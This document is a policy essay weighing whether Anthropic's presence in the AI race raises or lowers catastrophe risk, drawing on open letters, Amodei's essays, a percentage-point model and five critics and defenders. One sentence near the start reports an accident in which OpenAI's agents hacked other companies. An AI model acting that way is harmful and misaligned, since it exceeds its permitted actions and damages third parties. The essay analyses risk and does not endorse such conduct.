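On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They said no company could slow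 down alone because competitive pressure was so intense.

Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's signatories asked for ways to coordinate in future and did not call for a slowdown now. That made it easier for people at rival companies to sign, but it also makes the number of signatures weaker evidence that they would accept a limit.

Anthropic can claim only some of the credit for the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had already discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. People at OpenAI also had their own reasons for alarm. One of the strongest was an accident that OpenAI disclosed a week before the letter, in which its agents hacked other companies. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Pachocki as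 believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter. It proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that within two days the leaders of some of the world's largest AI companies had joined the call for a slowdown.

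Later that month, Anthropic's rivals signed the White House accord, which calls for each company to use an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Amodei presents this as similar to his own proposal. It is the best example from 2026 of rivals adopting something Anthropic had done first, and they did so in less than three weeks. But an outside auditor need not have the same access as an employee, and the companies didn't accept the limit on the rate of progress, the part of his plan that would have burdened them most.

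The US government had already ruled that out. Axios reports that in early September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. AI companies have used the same argument to explain why they keep building, and Amodei still writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also supports export controls and talks with China. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Still, a developer that has spent years warning about Chinese AI will find it harder to persuade officials that the United States can safely slow down.

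Companies may also have undermined their public appeals for regulation by lobbying against it in private. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. If he is right, a rival chief executive's public support for regulation means less than it appears to, and a careful developer in the lead that lobbied for binding rules would be doing something its rival would not.

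In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Congress may become more receptive, since the Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh notes in a follow-up post.

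By early December 2026, Anthropic's position had helped win it a hearing, statements of support from its rivals and a voluntary accord that included something like one of its proposals. It had not won any limit on the speed of AI development. Anthropic was responsible for only part of the change in mood, which also came from OpenAI's accident and AI's rapid progress, and these would have alarmed people without Anthropic. Its contribution may still be larger than anything it could achieve by using up a few months of its lead.

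In Gan's model, a shared rule that delays the end of takeoff by 12 months lowers the risk from 75% to 47%, or 28 percentage points. Using up a three-month lead lowers it by about two points if the leader accounts for a third of the risk. A developer would then do as much good by making the shared rule eight points more likely as by using up its lead. If the leader accounted for all the risk, it would have to make the rule about 25 points more likely. Nobody knows how much Anthropic has changed the odds of such a rule, but eight points is not a high threshold for a developer with close rivals and a short lead.

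### Stepping back in public

A careful developer might influence governments more by giving up its lead than by keeping it, so this calculation doesn't show that it has to stay in front. Anthropic disagrees. The blogger Stephen Downes, commenting on Amodei's September essay, quotes the company's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

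The objection to this view is that if a leading company shut down, people would be more likely to believe its warnings, because it would have sacrificed its own business. When a company calls its product a threat to humanity but keeps building it, people ask why it doesn't stop. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, began warning the public about its dangers in 2023. This probably had little direct effect on the pace of research, but it led many researchers and officials to take the danger more seriously. A country that stopped first might likewise find it easier to persuade others.

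A shutdown by the leader might also deprive its rivals of work to copy. If copying really supplies about 80% of a distant follower's progress, that follower would slow down, though a rival with its own ideas and as many chips as the leader would barely be affected. A shutdown could also make investors more cautious and discourage people from entering the field. These effects could be large, but investors might instead decide that the company had failed and move their money to its rivals, and politicians might lose interest once the shutdown was no longer news.

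No company has tried anything like this, but individuals have. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The exchange had no obvious effect on government policy. But a company's withdrawal would be far more visible, so Coxon's departure is weak evidence of what one would achieve.

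Anthropic's pause in November was also a weak test. The company stayed in the race, its delay was short and its shares rose, so officials had little reason to see the pause as a sacrifice. On the same figures as before, withdrawing would have to make a common rule at least eight percentage points more likely than staying would, to make up for the lost chance to use a three-month lead. The required increase would be larger if the company's departure left less careful developers to build the most dangerous systems. Withdrawing could also bring a greater gain if nobody took the company's place, since that would remove one source of danger.

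## Combining the three effects into one judgement

Whether the world is better off with Anthropic in the race depends on effects that work in opposite directions. An overall judgement requires converting the effects on how soon advanced AI arrives, how intense the race is and who leads it into a common unit. The natural unit is percentage points of probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe.

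### A sum in percentage points

The simplest method is to add the effects up:

change in risk = (months earlier × points per month) + points from pressure − (rise in the chance that a careful developer leads × points that its leading saves).

A hypothetical company whose founders worry about AI brings transformative AI forward by 3 months. Each of those months adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, for a total of 0.6. The company adds another 2 points by intensifying the race. It also raises the chance that a careful developer leads by 15 percentage points. If a catastrophe is 20 points less likely under a careful leader than under a careless one, this last effect lowers the risk by 0.15 × 20 = 3 points, and the company lowers the risk by 0.4 points overall. If the difference between leaders is only 10 points, the effect lowers the risk by 1.5 points, and the company raises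 the risk by 1.1 points overall. The company leaves the risk unchanged if the difference is 2.6/0.15, or about 17 points.

Two people could therefore agree about everything the company did and still disagree about whether it did good, because the answer depends on how a careful leader would behave in a situation that nobody has faced yet. The other inputs matter too:

| What changes in the example | Change in risk |
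|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.4 points |
| The company adds no pressure | −2.4 points |
| A careful leader saves 10 points, not 20 | +1.1 points |
| The date moves by 12 months, not 3 | +1.4 points |
| The chance of a careful leader rises by 5 percentage points, not 15 | +1.6 points |
| The 3 months come out of the takeoff period, at 2 points each | +5.0 points |

The last row has the largest effect. If the lost months are late ones, the company's harms add 8 points of risk, and a careful leader has to lower the risk by 53 points for the company to break even. That is possible only if the risk under a careless leader is at least 53%.

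A law or agreement that limits every developer counts in the pressure term, which can be negative, because it weakens the incentive to trade safety for speed. If a shared rule on speed saves 28 points, as in Gan's model, a company that made such a rule 8 percentage points more likely would save about 2.2 points, enough to cancel all the pressure in the example.

The formula leaves out the benefit of safety work that spreads to other companies. A company can invent a safety method that its rivals adopt, or publish evidence that changes how they train their models, and either would lower the risk whichever company leads. This benefit should be subtracted as a separate term. Where the company raises the risk by 1.1 points, its safety work would cancel out the increase if it made everyone's systems safer by the same amount. If the total risk is 25%, that is less than a twentieth of it.

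### How the terms affect each other

Adding the terms assumes they are independent, which they rarely are. A careful leader lowers the risk largely by spending time or money that a careless one would not, and a tighter race leaves it with less of both. If pressure from the new company cuts that reduction from 20 points to 12, careful leadership lowers the risk by only 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 points. The company then raises the overall risk by 0.8 points instead of lowering it by 0.4.

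The pressure also weakens any careful developer that would have led without the newcomer. Suppose the chance of such a leader was already 25%. The world loses 8 points of saving in those cases, or 2 points on average, which could account for the whole pressure term.

Calculating the risk with and without the company, then subtracting, is safer. If the risk under a careless leader is 50%, and without the company there is a 25% chance of a careful leader that lowers the risk by 20 points, the risk without the company is 50 − 0.25 × 20 = 45%. With the company, the chance of a careful leader is 40%, a careful leader lowers the risk by 12 points, and the earlier date adds 0.6 points, so the risk is 50 − 0.40 × 12 + 0.6 = 45.8%. The difference is again 0.8 points, but this method makes it harder to forget that pressure also affects careful rivals.

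Averages can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the founders don't know whether they are joining a close race or a spread-out one. In a close race, a newcomer can easily reach the front but will have no lead to give up, so the company raises the chance of a careful leader by 25 percentage points, and such a leader lowers the risk by 5 points. In a spread-out race, the figures are 5 and 35. If both kinds of race are equally likely, the averages are 15 and 20, as in the original example, and multiplying them gives a reduction of 3 points. But the actual reduction is 1.25 points in the close race and 1.75 in the spread-out one, for an average of 1.5. The company therefore raises the risk by 1.1 points overall, although every average input is the same as before.

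### Counting each month once

Pressure makes rivals hurry, so some months may be counted in both the date term and the pressure term. One way to separate them is to ask how far the date would have moved if no rival had noticed the company. Suppose 2 of the 3 months in the example came from the company's own research, and the third came from rivals that sped up in response. If the 2 points of pressure already include that speed-up, only 2 months belong in the date term, and the total is 0.4 + 2 − 3 = −0.6 points instead of −0.4.

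The mistake is small here because an early month adds little risk. In the takeoff period it could double the reported harm, because in Gan's model the extra risk from a stronger contest comes from the shorter takeoff itself.

The alternative is to count every lost month in the date term and keep the pressure term for other harm, such as skipped tests. This suits evidence that doesn't show how many months a company gained, such as Google's reported willingness to accept more risk after ChatGPT. Either method works if the same person uses it throughout.

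### Five verdicts on Anthropic

Few people who have judged Anthropic publicly added up the three effects in this way, but most of their arguments fit into such a sum. Remmelt Ellen, a critic from within the safety movement, argued in 2025 that the company's founders had in effect been moderate accelerationists. Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, argued the same year that its leaders had broken or quietly dropped safety promises, and that its part in the race makes everyone's death sooner and more likely.

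The broadest attack came in November 2026. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared the day before Anthropic went public and had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

Two of the most detailed defences come from people who work at Anthropic. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains why he joined the company in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He considers Anthropic "net positive in expectation", though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. Holden Karnofsky, who joined earlier that year, defended the company in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He is married to Anthropic's president and told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that he wasn't exactly a neutral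 party.

| | Earlier date | Pressure | Careful leadership | Safety work that others use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen | Counts it as years | Counts it, without an estimate | Assumes it is worth almost nothing | Assumes it is worth almost nothing |
| Samin | Asserts it, without an estimate | Counts racing and lobbying | Doubts that Anthropic is careful | Grants that some research is useful |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Omits it | Counts racing and lobbying | Denies that Anthropic is safe | Omits it |
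| Carlsmith | Counts it as a cost, without an estimate | Counts it as a cost, without an estimate | Trusts Anthropic more than some rivals | Counts it as a main benefit, without an estimate |
| Karnofsky | Assumes it is slight | Assumes it is close to zero | Hopes responsible companies stay ahead | Counts it as the main benefit, without an estimate |

None of the five quantifies the risk from pressure or the value of a careful leader, so none establishes whether the total effect is positive or negative. But their disagreements show which inputs would determine the answer.

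### How many months, and whose?

Ellen estimates the largest effect on AI's timing. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and he holds Anthropic's future founders responsible for much of that. His account relies on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. In 2019, Dario Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when top university labs considered ten chips a luxury. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, to increase its lead time.

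An earlier step, demonstrating an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019, may have mattered as much. It won over Bill Gates, the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI, just enough for the deal to go ahead. Ellen argues that without the demonstration, OpenAI might not have received $1 billion from Microsoft or had the means to train GPT-3.

Other companies were also building larger models, which makes "years" less certain. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. But Microsoft had announced a model with 17 billion in February 2020, a year after GPT-2 appeared with 1.5 billion. If that trend had continued, a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared less than a year after GPT-3, though GPT-2 had helped to start the trend. Ellen's evidence about money is stronger. After GPT-3, Google's head of research, Jeff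 Dean, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Hao concludes that no other company or investor put unlimited sums into scaling before then.

At 0.15 points for an early month, three years would add roughly 5.4 points. The monthly figure rests on Gan's inputs and a guess about how much early safety work lasts. However, investors who start late can make up much of a delay. If they would have made up two of the three years, the harm falls to roughly 1.8 points, or less if the rush to catch up would itself have been dangerous.

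Ellen believes the founders accelerated AI so much that nothing else they did could compensate. The date effect alone doesn't support this. Even a date effect of 5.4 points would be offset if the founders raised the chance of a careful leader by 15 percentage points and such a leader reduced the risk by 36 points. That would be difficult, but possible if the risk is as high as 75%. Ellen rules it out because he also thinks controlling AGI well enough to stay safe is intractable, so a careful leader could do little to reduce the risk.

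That belief also makes a month of delay less valuable, since delay then matters mainly because it gives people longer to live and to organise a ban. Ellen's position is still consistent, because he wishes the safety movement had looked for allies and tried to prevent dangerous scaling when it saw GPT-1. But he would need to judge the lost months by how much they reduced the chance of stopping AI, and he doesn't.

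Karnofsky expects a smaller effect, even from a larger withdrawal than Anthropic's. He thinks that if everyone who shares his worries had nothing to do with AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because other people would snap up the investment and much of the talent. Wiblin suggested this might have been less true around 2019, when there were few developers and their leaders were more anxious. Karnofsky agreed that a withdrawal ten years earlier would have slowed AI more, though only moderately. He also thought each month of delay would have been worth less then, because people would have done little with it.

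Karnofsky and Ellen therefore disagree less about the early date than it seems. Both think safety-minded people sped up AI more in its early years than a later withdrawal would slow it, but Karnofsky gives the months of speedup less weight than Ellen does.

### Would rivals race anyway?

Karnofsky rejects the idea that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma they would all like to escape. He thinks too many of them don't believe in the danger or don't mind it. He expects those developers would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring ambitious people. Carlsmith similarly argues that some developers plan to keep going whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint can't be part of a policy that all developers share.

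Events have since weakened this argument. In July 2025, Karnofsky said he would look foolish if everyone secretly wanted to slow down. Fourteen months later, the leaders of several rival companies publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. They didn't accept any limit on their own speed, so they may not have meant it. But if they did mean it, they can't all have been indifferent to the danger.

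Even if Karnofsky is right about his rivals' attitudes, the pressure term isn't zero. A developer that would never agree to slow down can still speed up when a new competitor appears, as the labs in Gan's model do. Karnofsky's argument mainly answers the charge that Anthropic betrayed a possible agreement. The charge that Anthropic frightened its rivals into speeding up needs a different answer, such as evidence that those rivals were already going as fast as they could.

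Samin's complaints about lobbying also belong in the pressure category. He says Anthropic tried to weaken or defeat safety rules in the European Union, California and New York while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. In a discussion of his views, a lab employee replied that a law can require every developer to have a safety policy without specifying its details. The employee said it would have been a serious mistake to lock in what people believed about such policies in 2023.

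Lobbying that made a shared rule on speed seven percentage points less likely would add about as much as all the pressure in the invented example. But the state bills that Samin discusses wouldn't have limited developers' speed, so the loss from weakening them was probably much smaller, unless the bills would have led to stricter laws.

Anthropic has since asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that improves AI. This is a point in its favour, although the details of its proposals matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged a leaked draft bill from the company "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law.

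*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", but it doesn't address whether the company hastened AI. Its signatories, whom the Center for AI Safety called a "rare coalition", could hardly have agreed on the timing. They include the heads of groups that campaign for a pause in AI development as well as Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of accelerating it. The campaigners would welcome a month's delay, while Verdon would see it as a loss. They can all object to a company that seeks power in the name of safety, but that shared objection doesn't show whether they think the world would be safer without the company.

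### What is Anthropic's care worth?

Samin's evidence bears most directly on whether Anthropic will stay careful. Besides Dustin Moskovitz, he names another early investor, Nishad Singh, a former executive of the crypto exchange FTX, who came away believing that the company wouldn't push the frontier. Samin also compares two statements about the danger. In March 2023, Anthropic said it should act as though making AI safe might prove extremely hard until it had enough evidence to the contrary. In July 2025, Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the claim that developers won't be able to control AI. Samin asks what evidence would change Anthropic's leaders' minds and finds no published answer.

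These are good reasons to lower one's estimate of how careful Anthropic is under pressure. They lower the leadership term by less than they seem to, because that term also depends on how careful the developers Anthropic displaced are. Samin says Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbyists tell officials much the same thing about the risk of extinction. If the two companies are alike in other ways too, Anthropic's lead neither helps nor harms. The lead does harm only if Anthropic is less careful than the companies it displaced, which Samin doesn't try to show. He also wrote before Anthropic paused its releases in November 2026, which is evidence that it is careful under pressure.

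Carlsmith says he would be less comfortable working at some of Anthropic's competitors, because he feels better about Anthropic's attitude to safety. But his case doesn't depend on Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices, and he is wary of any argument that requires the company to do good in ways that would cripple its business. He thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

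Wiblin worried that the most reckless developer near the front would determine the outcome, however careful the others were. Whether he is right could matter even more than Anthropic's character. Karnofsky disagreed, replying that people who want to prevent a disaster usually succeed when they have most of the resources. For example, most countries have fairly good law and order even though criminals ignore rules that bind the police. He expects that several reasonably safe AI systems could detect and resist a dangerous one, provided that the reckless developers are behind.

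In Gan's model of a leading country with one follower, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the risk by 51 points if the first to finish ends the danger from both countries, but by only five if the follower carries on. With these figures, the invented company would lower the risk by about 5 points in the first case and raise it by almost 2 in the second. People who argue about Anthropic's broken promises seldom mention whether the first to finish would end the danger, but the answer can reverse the verdict even if they agree about the promises.

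### Safety work that others can use

Both defenders give most weight to benefits that don't require Anthropic to win. Carlsmith lists safety research on frontier models, public demonstrations of frightening behaviour, better industry standards and support for the right regulations and pauses. He feels worse about a world without Anthropic than about one with it.

One forum writer, who is unsure whether Anthropic has done good overall, suggests that if only OpenAI and Google DeepMind were at the front, AI companies might cooperate less with the UK's AI Security Institute and run fewer safety tests. The safety movement might also lack the hundreds of billions of dollars it expects to receive, presumably from people who own Anthropic shares. That sum is conceivable, since Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. But the money is useful only if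 there is time to spend it, so hastening AI reduces this benefit too.

Karnofsky is most excited about making promising safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. He says that RLHF and training a model on written principles have spread throughout the industry, though he admits that some people see these as commercial improvements. A more recent example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Anthropic first had to make them work, then make them cheap enough for others to adopt.

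Karnofsky compares this with animal welfare campaigns that he supported at Open Philanthropy. Campaigners persuaded many food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs, and he estimates that about half of the companies, perhaps more, kept their promises. He thinks the campaigns worked because the change was cheap. The comparison supports his claim that companies can improve without a law, but it also suggests that rivals are unlikely to copy a long delay or a costly test, and those may be what the most dangerous systems need. Karnofsky says he sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy.

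Another defence relies on the small size of the safety field. A participant in the discussion of Samin's views put spending on AI capabilities at $200 billion and spending on safety at $0.1 billion. If a company added $10 billion to capabilities and $0.9 billion to safety, safety spending would rise tenfold, while capabilities spending would rise by only 5%. That 5% would bring AI forward by about 19 days if the underlying spending doubles every nine months.

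The other participant answered that making AI safe may require a series of insights, each depending on the last, so extra money would do little to speed up the work. The defence also assumes that a company's safety budget goes to reducing the risk of catastrophe, when much of it may go to making products behave well for customers. And it leaves out pressure, which doesn't depend on how the company divides its budget. The defence is still a fair reply to anyone who treats every dollar spent on capabilities as a loss, because the first dollars spent on a neglected problem may achieve far more than those spent on capabilities.

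### Signs of a faulty sum

Critics and defenders of Anthropic tend to make the same mistakes, and the wording often gives them away.

- Some people compare the company with a different alternative world for each effect. The sign is that its staff have other jobs in only half of the argument. A critic may assume that Anthropic's engineers would not otherwise have advanced AI, while crediting its safety researchers with all the work they might have done elsewhere. Carlsmith reminds readers to imagine what everyone at the company would be doing instead. He also warns that his own comparison might mislead, because Anthropic has concentrated so much of the safety movement's talent in one place.

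- Defenders sometimes say that "someone would have built it anyway", then list safety methods as though nobody else would have developed them. Ellen points out that any company with a popular chatbot would have had to make it behave, since customers and regulators would have demanded it.

- An argument that goes straight from "sooner" to "worse" has left out the price of a month. It should say at what stage the months were lost and what people would have done with them.

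- "Shorter timelines" and "race dynamics" often appear side by side in a list of harms. That is harmless while neither has a number, but anyone who adds numbers needs to say which of the lost months came from the race.

- Evidence may be older than the decision it is supposed to settle. GPT-3 belongs in a verdict on Anthropic's founders, but they trained it at OpenAI. For someone deciding whether to support Anthropic now, it matters only as a clue to how its leaders will behave.

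- Advice to one person may rest on figures for a whole company. Carlsmith thinks that some people do good by working on safety at companies that do more harm than Anthropic. An engineer who makes models more capable and a researcher who looks for their flaws can also have opposite effects at the same company. Each of them needs a separate sum.

- Words such as "safe" and "responsible" may appear without any mention of who would lead instead. Mowshowitz observes that a company can be the best of the available options and still not be good enough. If a careful leader lowers the risk from 50% to 40%, it is right to prefer that leader and also right to call it unsafe. The first judgement doesn't excuse the company from doing better, and the second doesn't mean that the world would be safer without it.

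- Some verdicts would survive any change in the numbers. A useful question for their authors is how small the date effect, or how large the saving from a careful leader, would have to be before they changed their minds. Karnofsky, who is confident that Anthropic does good, also thinks that a typical AI safety project has only a slightly better than even chance of helping in the long run. Someone who gives far higher odds for a whole company should be able to say which of its effects is so much easier to predict.
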